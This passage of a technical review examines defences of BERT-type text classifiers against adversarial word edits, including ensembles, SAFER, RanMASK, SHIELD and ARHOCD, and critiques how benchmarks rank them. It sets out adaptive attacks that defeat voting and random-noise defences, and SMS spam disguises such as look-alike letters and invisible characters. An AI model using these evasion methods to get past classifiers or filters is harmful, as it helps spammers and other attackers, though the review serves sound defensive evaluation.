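The diversity score can be above zero only if there are at least as many wrong classes as members. A sentiment classifier has one wrong class for each text, so every member's vector is the number 1 and the diversity of two or more members is always zero. AG News has three wrong classes, which allows at most three members, and CIFAR-10 has nine, enough for a small ensemble. Le and colleagues used five members on tasks with two or three classes, where the score is always zero and its logarithm is undefined. They must have changed the formula somehow, so their results on these tasks are poor evidence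 about the original method.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out that Pang and colleagues had not tried the kind of adaptive black-box attack it uses, even though such attacks should fail if the ensemble's members really share fewer weaknesses.

Making each member of an ensemble more robust may also make the members more alike. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited how sharply image networks could respond to a change in the input. Each network became more robust, but adversarial examples transferred between them more often. If adversarial training has a similar effect on text classifiers, an ensemble of adversarially trained models could gain less than its members' individual results suggest.

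### Many predictions from one model

Five copies of BERT need five times the memory of one. Randomised smoothing avoids this by running one classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input and combining the results.

SAFER makes the copies by replacing words with random synonyms. If an attacker has changed "perfect" to "spotless", SAFER will change it again in some copies, perhaps to "flawless" or back to "perfect". If the attacker has swapped three words, and each has five equally likely options in the defender's list, on average only one copy in 125 keeps all three of the attacker's words. The defence works only if the defender's list contains useful alternatives to the attacker's choices, which is why SAFER's accuracy dropped when the attacker and defender used separate lists.

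RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, needs no synonym list. It hides a random share of the words in each copy, so that many copies contain few or none of the attacker's edits. The share matters a great deal. Take a 44-word news item in which the attacker has changed four words. If RanMASK hides 40 of the 44 words, the chance that a copy shows none of the altered ones is

(40 × 39 × 38 × 37) / (44 × 43 × 42 × 41) = 0.67

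If RanMASK hides only two words, about 5 per cent, no copy can hide all four edits, and 82 per cent of the copies hide none of them. With heavy masking, however, the classifier must guess the topic from about four words. In the TextDefender benchmark, RanMASK's clean accuracy on AG News was 91.7 per cent when it hid 90 per cent of the words, compared with 94.5 per cent for ordinary BERT.

The same calculation leads to a guarantee. Copies that hide all four altered words are identical before and after the attack, so their votes can't change, which leaves at most 33 per cent of the votes that can. If more than 83 per cent of all possible copies vote for the right label, that label keeps its majority whichever four words the attacker picks. The defender can only sample the copies, so in practice a guarantee uses a cautious lower estimate of the winning share. It covers only a stated number of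 changed words. It also requires voting, because a few copies with extreme scores could outweigh the rest if the defender averaged logits instead.

Li and colleagues tested both methods with averaged logits, using 100 copies of each text on AG News and 16 on IMDB. On IMDB under TextFooler, SAFER kept 39.5 per cent accuracy and RanMASK 22.0, compared with 10.3 for undefended BERT. Both methods also improved accuracy on AG News, but only moderately, as the next table shows. Both make classification and testing slower. TextFooler sent SAFER about 350 queries per AG News item, and each query required 100 predictions, so attacking 1,000 items took some 35 million predictions.

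### What happens when the copies vote

Li and colleagues then repeated the AG News test with voting instead of averaging. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Averaged logits | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | – |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 78.6 |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 94.5 | 21.5 | 68.6 |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 91.7 | 37.9 | 47.9 |

Voting raised SAFER's accuracy by 46.8 points without changing its classifier or its method of making copies. Most of this gain probably comes from depriving the attacker of a score to guide the attack.

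Suppose that SAFER makes 100 copies of a positive review, and that the positive logit exceeds the negative one by 4.6 in each copy. An edit reduces this gap to 2.0 in every copy. With averaging, the positive probability drops from 0.99 to 0.88, so the attacker knows that the edit helped and keeps it while trying others. With voting, all 100 copies are still classified as positive, so the score stays at 100 per cent and the edit looks useless. If no replacement for a word lowers the score, TextFooler leaves that word unchanged, even when replacing two or three such words together would have flipped the label.

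The differences between the rows support this explanation. Hiding 5 per cent of the words produces nearly identical copies that keep most of the attacker's edits. With averaged logits, this added only 2.4 points to undefended BERT's accuracy, but voting then added another 47.1. Hiding 90 per cent removes far more of the edits, but voting added only 10.0 points. Copies that differ this much often disagree, so the vote share still moves when the text changes, and the attacker can use those movements to choose edits.

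This resembles the overconfident classifiers of Raina and colleagues, but their correction, rescaling the logits, doesn't help here because it doesn't change which label each copy chooses. A vote of 100 to 0 stays the same at any temperature. Li and colleagues recommend averaging logits when trying to prove that a defence works.

Voting may still protect a system whose attackers know only the standard tools. But an operator can hide the scores of a single BERT just as easily, by returning only the label. A fair test would compare voting with a single model that also returns only labels. The comparison of SAFER's 78.6 per cent with undefended BERT's 19.1 per cent is not such a test, because only BERT's scores were visible to the attacker.

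### SHIELD's random output heads

SHIELD, the defence from Le and colleagues, also tries to confuse the attacker's search, but it needs neither copies of the text nor copies of the network. It keeps a trained classifier and replaces only the last layer with several small networks, called heads. Each head computes its own logits from the same representation of the text. The combined logits are

ŷ = (1/K) · (α_1·w_1·y_1 + … + α_K·w_K·y_K)

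- K is the number of heads, which was five in the tests.
- y_j is the vector of logits from head j.
- w_j is a weight that a small trained layer computes for head j from the text's representation and all the heads' logits.
- α_j is a random factor between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each query.

The random factors add up to 1 and come from

α = softmax((w + g) / τ)

where g is random noise and τ is a temperature. A small τ puts nearly all the weight on one head.

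For example, suppose an ensemble has three heads in which the positive logit exceeds the negative one by 3, 1 and −1, with weights of 2, 1 and 1 and τ = 1. If the noise is zero, the factors are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, and the combined gap is 1.15, which gives a positive probability of 0.76. If the noise is −0.5, 1.5 and 0, the factors become 0.23, 0.63 and 0.14, and the probability drops to 0.65. An attacker who had changed a word between the two queries would wrongly conclude that the change had caused the drop.

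The weights also depend on the text, so different edits can give the most weight to different heads. Training encourages the heads to rely on different features by making their gradients less similar, much as Diversity Training does. It also selects one, two or three hidden layers for each head.

Five heads add 8.3 per cent to BERT's parameter count, whereas four more copies of BERT would add 400 per cent. Most of the network runs only once per text. Le and colleagues found SHIELD about three times as fast in use as the two diversity methods.

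SHIELD raised accuracy under attack in 154 of 168 combinations of network, dataset and attack. On short film reviews under TextFooler, BERT's accuracy rose from 8 to 26 per cent and RoBERTa's from 5 to 39 per cent. Neither part of the method produced gains this large alone. In a separate test where RoBERTa started at 6 per cent, it reached 13 per cent with only the random weighting and 7 per cent with only the varied heads. Le and colleagues chose τ for each dataset using TextFooler and DeepWordBug on validation texts, so neither is a held-out attack in these results.

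Le and colleagues also state that, with a small enough τ, the noise never changes the ranking of the heads, so repeated runs agree. The formula doesn't support this in general, because it adds the noise before dividing by τ. With the weights in the example, the noise would put a different head first about 42 per cent of the time, whatever the value of τ. The ranking is stable only if the differences between the trained weights are much larger than the noise.

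### Attacks designed for these defences

An attacker who knows about the voting or the noise can work around it, so a convincing evaluation should include at least one such adaptive attack.

A tester has the model, so they can run TextFooler on the version of SAFER that averages logits, then try the successful examples on the version that votes. Many may well transfer, because the two versions have the same classifier, synonyms and clean accuracy. A real attacker would need the model or a good copy of it. The test is easy to run, since the tester already needs the averaged version for the main results.

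An attacker can also work from the predicted label alone, starting with a heavily edited text that the ensemble already gets wrong and restoring the original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong. This needs no scores, so a unanimous vote gives the attacker as much useful information as an averaged probability. Li and colleagues noted in 2021 that voting forces attackers to rely on labels and that the literature had no effective attack on voting ensembles, but they did not develop one.

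An attacker can remove most of SHIELD's noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. If the score for a fixed text has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean of 25 answers has a standard deviation of 0.01. The result is an ordinary classifier whose weights depend on the text, and a greedy search can attack it in the usual way. This takes 25 times as many queries. TextFooler needed 317 queries per AG News item against undefended BERT, so this version would need about 7,900, well above TextDefender's limit of 2,200 for an item of average length. A benchmark with that limit would block the attack and make the defence look stronger than it is.

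The extra queries an attacker needs help the defence where the operator can limit or charge for them. But they delay the attacker without making the classifier more accurate on edited text. A paper should therefore report results with averaged logits or repeated queries in a separate column from results with votes or single noisy answers.

### ARHOCD: several detectors and several paraphrases

The most elaborate recent design combines different networks with different versions of the text. Chai and colleagues published ARHOCD (Adversarially Robust Harmful Online Content Detector) in December 2025. It works as follows:

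1. Llama, an open language model, writes several paraphrases of the incoming post. Chai and colleagues chose an open model because many others refuse to process harmful text.
2. Five classifiers (BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ALBERT) each estimate the probability that the post is harmful, once for the original and once for every paraphrase.
3. A weighted average of all these probabilities decides the label.

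With ten paraphrases, this requires 55 predictions per post in addition to running the language model. But a paraphrase can undo any kind of edit, including misspellings and rewritten sentences, whereas SAFER can only change words on its list.

Initially, a classifier gets less weight if its answers vary a lot between paraphrases, and a paraphrase gets less weight if the classifiers disagree on it. A small neural network then learns to refine these weights. Training alternates between the classifiers and the weighting network. Both train on attacked texts, but their data is kept separate because the weighting network would otherwise learn to set weights based on the classifiers' answers to texts they had already memorised.

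Chai and colleagues support the design with a lower limit on the chance of a correct label. For one classifier and N paraphrases it is

1 − σ² / ((N + 1) · δ²)

where σ² is the variance of a single prediction and δ is the distance between the average prediction and the decision threshold. With σ² = 0.04, δ = 0.2 and nine paraphrases, the limit is 90 per cent. But the formula divides the variance by N + 1, which is correct only if the predictions vary independently. If all ten rise and fall together, the variance stays at 0.04 and the limit falls to zero. Paraphrases of one post, read by one classifier, are unlikely to be independent, so the formula can't guarantee much in practice.

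The first experiment left out the learned weights and tested only the effect of paraphrasing. The main dataset was PHEME, a collection of tweets labelled as rumours or not. The table shows attack success rates:

| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| BERT, text cleaned up by a language model | 19.4 | 21.0 | 19.8 | 34.5 |
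| BERT, averaged over paraphrases | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |
| Five classifiers, averaged over paraphrases | 12.1 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

TFAdjusted is Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. TREPAT edits texts using rewrites from a language model, and ExplainDrive uses an explanation tool to find the most important words, then alters them.

Most of the improvement came from having a language model rewrite the text at all. Asking it to clean up the text worked nearly as well as averaging over several paraphrases, and better under TREPAT. Someone with limited computing power should therefore try the simpler method first. Adding four more classifiers helped most under ExplainDrive, the strongest attack.

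Choosing the weights separately for each text seems to matter less. In *Adversarial Robustness through Dynamic Ensemble Learning*, Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024) describe ARDEL, which uses a second model to set the weights of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT for each text. In Chai and colleagues' test, the most successful of the four attacks succeeded against ARDEL 26.95 per cent of the time, compared with 26.97 per cent for an ensemble with fixed weights.

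The ablations of the complete ARHOCD point the same way. Chai and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and measured accuracy on attacked PHEME texts. The "known" attacks had supplied training examples, and the "new" one, ExplainDrive, had not:

| Version | Known attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ARHOCD | 85.6 | 82.9 |
| RoBERTa as the only classifier | 78.9 | 69.2 |
| Fixed weights for the classifiers | 84.6 | 81.7 |
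| No variance rule for the starting weights | 84.8 | 82.0 |
| No learned refinement of the weights | 85.0 | 82.4 |
| Adversarial training of the classifiers only | 84.2 | 82.5 |
| No adversarial training | 81.7 | 79.3 |

Under the new attack, using five classifiers instead of RoBERTa alone added 13.7 points, and adversarial training added 3.6. The whole weighting scheme added only about 1 point over fixed weights. One point is six or seven of the 643 tweets in the test set, although Chai and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times and found most of these differences statistically significant.

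The large gain from five classifiers needs the most caution. The second experiment tested every method on the same prepared set of attacked texts. Such a static test particularly favours ensembles, because texts that fool one network often fail to fool others, as Jin and colleagues' IMDB figures show. An attacker targeting the complete system would look for edits that survive paraphrasing and fool most of the classifiers at once. Testing this would be slow, even with only a few hundred queries per post, because each query would have to pass through the language model. But without such a test, the 82.9 per cent is best read as accuracy against attackers who cannot query ARHOCD.

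## Why published comparisons rank the defences differently

Published tests disagree on whether mixup adds anything to training on attack texts and whether adversarial training is the best of the older defences. Researchers often give the same name to different methods, limit the attacker differently and tune some methods more carefully than others. The SHIELD and TextDefender papers show how much these choices affect the results.

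### SHIELD's comparison

Le and colleagues tested their own defence and six others on short film reviews, hate speech and clickbait. They attacked each model with TextFooler, DeepWordBug and PWWS. For unaltered text they reported F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrongly assigned and missed labels.

In Le and colleagues' tests on recurrent networks, an ensemble of five models raised the average F1 from 0.86 to 0.89 but lowered average accuracy under attack from 27 to 24 per cent. More than half of that net loss came from one of the nine tests, DeepWordBug on hate speech, where accuracy fell from 26 to 12 per cent. Diversity Training averaged 36 per cent under attack and Adaptive Diversity Promoting 28 per cent. They left out BERT ensembles for lack of memory, so their results don't show how those would rank.

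The table gives accuracy under attack for the larger models, averaged over the three attacks:

| Model and defence | Film reviews | Hate speech | Clickbait | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 16 | 27 | 49 | 31 |
| BERT, mixup | 21 | 19 | 48 | 29 |
| BERT, adversarial training | 18 | 44 | 74 | 45 |
| BERT, SHIELD | 34 | 47 | 94 | 58 |
| RoBERTa, none | 13 | 11 | 39 | 21 |
| RoBERTa, mixup | 12 | 31 | 62 | 35 |
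| RoBERTa, adversarial training | 17 | 40 | 74 | 44 |
| RoBERTa, SHIELD | 46 | 45 | 94 | 62 |

Adversarial training beat mixup by a wide margin overall, but mixup was slightly ahead on film reviews with BERT. Mixup's effect also depended on the model, as it lowered BERT's accuracy on hate speech by 8 points but raised RoBERTa's by 19.

### The TextDefender results

Li and colleagues tested eleven defences on BERT, under the attack limits described earlier. The main results under TextFooler were:

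| Training | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 94.5 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 10.3 |
| Attack texts added | 94.4 | 38.6 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| Attack texts and mixup | 94.3 | 37.5 | 91.9 | 19.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 93.0 | 29.4 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 93.2 | 45.3 |

Adding attack texts beat FreeLB by 7 points on AG News but trailed it by 10 on IMDB. FreeLB++ ranked first on both datasets under TextFooler and TextBugger. Under BERT-Attack, it ranked first on IMDB but seventh of the eleven defences on AG News, behind adding attack texts and ordinary FreeLB.

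Neither paper covers all four families of defence. Le and colleagues did not test synonym augmentation or training on attack texts. Li and colleagues did not test an ensemble of separately trained models, and SAFER, their closest method to synonym augmentation, also combines predictions over many altered copies of the input. Evidence that one family beats the other three would therefore have to come from other studies.

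### One name for several methods

The two papers seem to disagree about mixup, but they tested different uses of it. Le and colleagues blended the embeddings of ordinary training texts, which shows whether mixup helps by itself. Li and colleagues added mixup to attack texts, which shows whether it improves augmentation. Mixup could easily help in one of these ways but not the other.

The real conflict is over whether adding mixup to training on attack texts helps. Si and colleagues, who proposed the combination, found that the better of two versions beat training on attack texts alone in all ten comparisons. In Li and colleagues' six TextDefender comparisons, adding mixup changed accuracy under attack by between −6.9 and +0.2 points.

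The choice of model may explain part of this. Si and colleagues' largest gain was for RoBERTa on IMDB, but Li and colleagues tested only BERT. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, Si and colleagues' two versions of mixup gained 1.4 and 14.3 points over attack texts alone. A benchmark using only the weaker version would show almost no benefit from mixup.

TextDefender's cap on changed words is a less likely cause, since attackers had to change more words to fool the models trained with mixup, so the cap should have helped those models. Tuning is a more plausible cause, because Si and colleagues adjusted their settings for each dataset and gave no reliable defaults. The cause remains uncertain without an experiment that varies the model, the version of mixup and the tuning separately. It's safest to treat mixup as an optional addition and to report results with attack texts alone beside it.

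"Adversarial training" is just as ambiguous. Le and colleagues used the single-step method of Miyato and colleagues, while TextDefender includes PGD, FreeLB and other multi-step methods. Other papers use the same term for adding attack texts to the training data, which TextDefender lists as a separate defence.

### Model, task and text length

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, provide a useful check on the effect of the model, because they adopted TextDefender's four attack limits. Their own defence moves a text's representation closer to those of natural texts before classifying it. They also retested three of the benchmark's methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pre-trained model of similar size. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler:

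| Defence | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa | AG News, XLNet | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 34.5 | 28.0 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| SAFER | 35.5 | 41.9 | 32.1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 16.7 |
| Dirichlet | 33.6 | 46.5 | 38.4 | 23.0 | 26.9 | 33.2 |
| ASCC | 31.4 | 41.0 | 33.4 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 11.1 |

With BERT, SAFER ranked first, Dirichlet second and ASCC third on both datasets, as in TextDefender. With XLNet, Dirichlet ranked first on both, and its score on IMDB was twice SAFER's. Other researchers can therefore reproduce a ranking on the same model but get a different one on another model of similar size.

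The effect of text length is harder to separate from other causes. TextDefender's results suggest that training on attack texts works better for short items and FreeLB for long ones, but the two datasets also differ in task and in the share of words that the attacker could change. Le and colleagues' results suggest that the task matters. Adversarial training added only 2 points to BERT's accuracy on short film reviews but 25 on clickbait headlines, which are also short. Perhaps an attacker can more easily reverse a film review by changing one or two opinion words, while clickbait depends on the style of the whole headline.

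### Attack limits

FreeLB added 12.5 and 19.1 points in TextDefender, but it barely helped in a later benchmark with looser limits. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler and TextBugger with the TextAttack library's default settings on several tasks, including two sets of brief film reviews. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on MR, one of the two review sets. DeBERTa is a newer model of the same general type as BERT.

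| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.9 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| PGD | 12.9 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| FreeLB | 6.7 | 5.5 | 8.6 |

PGD tripled BERT's accuracy under attack and nearly halved DeBERTa's. FreeLB changed accuracy by less than 3 points either way. Wang and Lin attacked the whole test set, which for MR is 1,066 reviews, so sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for scores this low. The random seed could add several more, so FreeLB's small gains and losses are weak evidence that it helps or hurts.

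Loose limits push every model's accuracy towards zero, so they are a likely reason for these low scores. But the datasets and training settings also differed from TextDefender's, and may have contributed.

Two papers can also state the same limits and still run different tests. Nguyen and Luu's undefended BERT scored 27.9 per cent on AG News and 2.3 on IMDB, compared with 19.1 and 10.3 in TextDefender. Their score was therefore 8.8 points higher on AG News but 8.0 points lower on IMDB. Nguyen and Luu also report longer average texts (53 and 314 words, compared with 44 and 208), so they may have counted words differently. A higher count would let the attacker change more words, which could explain the lower score on IMDB but not the higher one on AG News. The test samples and training runs also differed. An 8-point gain over a number taken from another paper is therefore weak evidence of a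 better defence, even if both papers state the same limits.

### Tuning and knowledge of the attack

Every comparison so far in this section comes from a paper that introduces a new defence, and the new defence has the best overall results. Researchers seldom publish a method that loses, so this pattern could appear even if all the results were correct. But researchers also usually know their own method better than the baselines and spend more time tuning it.

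TextDefender shows how much baseline settings can affect a ranking. Li and colleagues took most of these settings from the original papers, but chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ on each dataset. Ordinary FreeLB did worse than training on attack texts on AG News, but would have done better, by 45.8 to 38.6 per cent, with the larger perturbation limit from their other experiment. The order in the main table therefore depends partly on a perturbation limit that the original researchers had chosen to improve clean accuracy.

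Wang and Lin used the default settings in TextDefender's code: five steps of 0.03, an initial shift of 0.05 and a limit of 1. If each step has the stated length, the total shift can't exceed about 0.2, so the limit of 1 has no effect. Their results are fair evidence about FreeLB at those settings but not about FreeLB++. Training RoBERTa took 2.2 to 3.1 times as long with FreeLB as with normal training, and 4.1 to 10.2 times as long with PGD. These training times may discourage researchers from testing many settings.

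Knowledge of the attack gave SHIELD a more specific advantage. Le and colleagues tuned its temperature on TextFooler and DeepWordBug, trying four values for each dataset, but ran the baselines with standard settings, such as a Beta(1, 1) distribution for mixup. The table separates those two attacks from PWWS, the third in the comparison:

| Model and attacks | Adversarial training | SHIELD | Difference |
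|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, two tuning attacks | 43.7 | 58.7 | 15.0 |
| BERT, PWWS | 49.0 | 57.3 | 8.3 |
| RoBERTa, two tuning attacks | 42.3 | 62.5 | 20.2 |
| RoBERTa, PWWS | 46.7 | 61.0 | 14.3 |

SHIELD stayed ahead under PWWS, but by 6 or 7 points less, and on hate speech with BERT, adversarial training beat it by 47 to 43 per cent. Tuning probably explains some of the gap, though SHIELD may simply defend less well against PWWS. SHIELD also weights its heads at random, which misleads all three attacks, and none of the baselines had this advantage.

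Training on attack texts requires an attack to generate them, as Li and colleagues point out, while FreeLB doesn't need one. A table that ranks both methods should therefore list the attack used to generate the training texts.

### Baselines in recent papers

Recent papers still use these defences as baselines, but not always in their strongest form. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) uses FreeLB with the settings from the original FreeLB paper. It takes three steps of 0.025 to 0.15 each, depending on the dataset, and so covers a distance of at most 0.45. Beating this version doesn't show that a new method would beat FreeLB++.

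Other recent work compares defences on much smaller networks. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) introduced the Growth Bound Matrix. Each entry is an upper limit on how fast one output of a layer can change when one input changes. Training penalises the sum of the entries to reduce the effect of word swaps.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, replacing "perfect" with "spotless" moves the embedding from (1, 1) to (5, 1). If the matrix entry for the first dimension is 0.2, the output can change by at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

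Bouri and colleagues extended the method in June 2026 with S-GBT, which also penalises curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. They add a curvature term to the limit on the output's change and describe the result as tighter, but the first limit already holds everywhere, so adding a positive term can only loosen it. If the curvature entry is 0.1, the limit rises from 0.8 to 0.8 + ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. Any benefit must come from how the penalty changes training.

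Both papers tested convolutional networks and bidirectional LSTMs on IMDB and Yahoo! Answers. The LSTMs had a hidden size of only 64. The baselines included ASCC, synonym encoding and adversarial training with logit pairing, but not mixup, FreeLB or a model ensemble.

#### Baseline figures from an earlier paper

All 80 figures for normal training and four baselines in the 2025 paper match those in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022), and the 2026 paper repeats them. Independent experiments would almost never produce 80 identical results, so the later papers must have reused the numbers. Reuse saves computing time, but it is fair only if the later attacks ran in exactly the same way.

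The IMDB results that Bouri and Saoud reused from Yang and colleagues may have come from attacks set up differently from those used on the Growth Bound Matrix. In the reused rows, accuracy under PWWS and under particle swarm optimisation never differs by more than 2 points. For the Growth Bound Matrix, the two differ by about 8 points with both networks. Bouri and Saoud say that their two attacks used different synonym sources, while the similar scores in the reused rows suggest that Yang and colleagues may have given both attacks the same synonyms.

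The later tables also leave out Yang and colleagues' own method, which trains the embeddings so that synonyms lie close together and other words further apart. It beat the Growth Bound Matrix in six of the twelve comparisons that the papers share. With a convolutional network on IMDB, for example, it scored 81.1 per cent under PWWS, against 76.3 for the matrix. Bouri and Saoud report a gain of 0.4 points over the best baseline in that test, but their baseline figures come from Yang and colleagues' paper, where the omitted method scored 4.8 points higher than the Growth Bound Matrix.

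#### Accuracy under attack above clean accuracy

S-GBT's scores need converting before any comparison. On Yahoo! Answers, its convolutional network has a clean accuracy of 63.3 per cent and an accuracy under PWWS of 88.6. This is impossible under the usual definition. Bouri and colleagues measured accuracy under attack only on texts that the model had labelled correctly beforehand. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives an estimate on the usual scale:

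0.633 × 0.886 = 0.561, or 56.1 per cent

The table makes the same conversion for IMDB. All figures are for the convolutional network:

| Method | IMDB, clean | IMDB, PWWS | Yahoo, clean | Yahoo, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 89.7 | 0.6 | 72.6 | 6.8 |
| Logit pairing | 85.0 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| ASCC | 84.8 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 58.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 88.1 | 81.1 | 69.4 | 65.1 |
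| Growth Bound Matrix | 90.2 | 76.3 | 72.8 | 66.2 |
| S-GBT, as printed | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.3 | 88.6 |
| S-GBT, converted | 79.4 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 56.1 |

In the published figures, S-GBT beats the Growth Bound Matrix by 22.4 points on Yahoo! Answers, but after conversion it trails by 10.1 points. The converted figures put it behind in all twelve combinations of network, dataset and attack, though by less than 1 point for the LSTM on IMDB under PWWS. This comparison assumes that the 2025 figures use the ordinary measure, as Bouri and Saoud's description suggests.

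Both papers also use the term "certified" accuracy for their headline results, which are accuracies under a single attack, particle swarm optimisation. Surviving that attack doesn't guarantee that every permitted swap would fail to change the prediction. For the LSTM, the researchers computed the matrix only for the last cell in each direction, so it doesn't by itself bound the effect of a swap earlier in the text.

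#### What small networks can show about larger ones

Results from small networks can show that a training penalty works in principle, and these networks need little enough compute for repeated runs, but the results are much weaker evidence about BERT. Bouri and Saoud derive their matrix for LSTMs, convolutional networks and a state space model called S4, but not for BERT's attention layers. The set of practical baselines also changes with the model. Yang and colleagues omitted logit pairing and the certified method of Jia and colleagues from their BERT tests, because nobody had extended logit pairing to BERT and the certified method gives very loose bounds on it.

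In a table headed "BERT", Bouri and Saoud report that their method keeps 90.6 per cent accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler, with 92.1 per cent clean accuracy. However, their setup uses BERT as a frozen embedding layer and trains a smaller network on top, while the other rows come mostly from fine-tuned BERT models in TextDefender, where the attack had stricter limits. Their own test used TextFooler's default settings and 500 reviews. The reused figure for SAFER also seems to have changed, from 39.5 per cent in TextDefender to 9.5 per cent in their table.

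The 90.6 per cent score also means the attack changed fewer than 2 per cent of the correct labels, whereas the same training method left S4 with only 52.6 per cent under TextFooler on IMDB. A score this high is a reason to check whether the classifier's confidence still gives the attack a useful signal.

None of these comparisons ranks the defences on classifiers built on large language models. Wang and Lin left such models out because Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B had lower clean accuracy than BERT-type models in their preliminary tests.

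### How to read a results table

The following checks apply to a paper that claims to beat the older defences. The first four need only the paper and its sources.

1. **Identify each baseline.** Find out what "mixup" or "adversarial training" means, including the settings. For FreeLB, multiply the number of steps by the step length to see how far the embeddings could move.
2. **Check the measure.** Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy if both cover the same texts. If it does, multiply it by clean accuracy before comparing it with other papers.
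3. **Look at the undefended model.** For BERT under TextFooler, compare its score with TextDefender's. A gap of more than about 10 points suggests different limits, a different model or a problem with the attack.
4. **Trace the baseline figures.** If they match an earlier paper's, compare the attack settings and check whether the later table omits a stronger method from that paper.
5. **Compare the tuning.** Count how many settings the researchers tried for their method and for each baseline. Give most weight to attacks that they didn't use to choose any of those settings.
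6. **Break up the averages.** Look at each model, dataset and attack separately. A method that wins overall because of one easy task may not help on another.
7. **Compare the gain with chance variation.** Allow for both the size of the test sample and the spread across seeds. A 1-point lead from a single run doesn't establish a ranking.
8. **Look for a strong, simple baseline.** For BERT, that means FreeLB++ or PGD with enough steps, and attack texts regenerated during training. If the table has only three-step FreeLB and attack texts made once, the new method may still be useful, but the comparison hasn't shown that it beats the older families.

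If a paper fails the second or fourth check, its ranking shouldn't be used until someone has converted the scores or rerun the baselines. If it fails only the last check, the result still holds against the baselines in the table, for the models and attacks tested.

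## Testing with unfamiliar attacks and more attack effort

The operator of a spam filter cannot choose which attack a spammer uses or how long the spammer keeps trying. Most of the tests described so far used a few well-known attacks, often the same ones used to generate the training texts, and stopped each attack at a single limit. A defence that does well in such a test may still fail against a different kind of edit or a more persistent attacker.

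### Holding out a whole kind of attack

A held-out attack reveals little if it works in much the same way as the attacks used in training. TextFooler and PWWS both swap words for synonyms, for example, so a model trained on one has already met much of what the other does. It is better to sort attacks by what they change:

1. Group the attacks into kinds, such as misspellings, word swaps, inserted sentences, full rewrites and changes to the character codes.
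2. Train one model on one or two attacks. Keep the rest out of training, and don't use them to choose settings either.
3. Train a second model on all the attacks.
4. Run every attack against both models and an undefended one.

The second model shows what the defence can do when the defender knows the attack. Its lead over the first is the generalisation gap:

gap = accuracy after training on all attacks − accuracy after training without this one

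The comparison needs an undefended model because a small gap can mean that the attack was weak. Suppose that, under a held-out attack, accuracy is 90 per cent for the model trained on every attack and 85 per cent for the model trained without the held-out attack, a gap of 5 points. If the undefended model scores 40 per cent, the restricted training achieved 45 of the 50 points gained by full training. If the undefended model scores 84 per cent, the restricted training achieved only one of the six points gained by full training.

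### Spam filters and look-alike letters

Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, applied this kind of test to filters for text messages. They used 67,010 messages from 2012 to 2024 and nine ways of disguising spam. Six are visible: adding a space inside a word, inserting letters, deleting letters, swapping letters, replacing letters with similar symbols (such as "0" for "o"), and swapping whole words. These edits change only the 500 most frequent spam keywords and leave links and phone numbers unchanged.

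The other three disguises are hard or impossible to see. One inserts invisible characters, and another replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "a" for a Latin one. The third uses control characters that change the order in which a phone displays the text. Salman and colleagues sent ten messages of each kind to an Android phone and an iPhone. The first two disguises arrived intact but the third did not, so spammers could not use it in practice.

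#### The apps and models

To test three filtering apps, the researchers sent messages from a new SIM card and recorded by hand which ones each app flagged. The table shows the percentage of spam that the apps caught, with the share of legitimate messages they wrongly flagged in the last row:

| Messages | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered spam | 89.6 | 78.5 | 79.3 |
| Words swapped | 72.5 | 68.6 | 72.2 |
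| Spaces inside words | 47.3 | 51.4 | 54.8 |
| Invisible characters | 42.6 | 45.2 | 46.3 |
| Look-alike letters | 41.2 | 42.7 | 40.4 |
| Legitimate messages flagged | 4.1 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

Inserting a single space into a keyword got about half the spam past each app. Word swaps, which most research on text attacks examines, were the least effective.

Three online spam-detection services did badly even without an attack. SpamHunter caught 14.6 per cent of the spam and OOPSpam 31.3 per cent. Plino caught 83.4 per cent but also flagged 65.0 per cent of the legitimate messages. Salman and colleagues also downloaded 33 free spam models, but only 11 ran. The best seven caught 68 to 91 per cent of unaltered spam in the full test, and 18 to 71 per cent of spam disguised with look-alike letters.

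They then trained seven detectors of their own. The best, a small BERT with 28.8 million parameters, correctly labelled 99.3 per cent of unaltered messages.

#### What carried over to unfamiliar attacks

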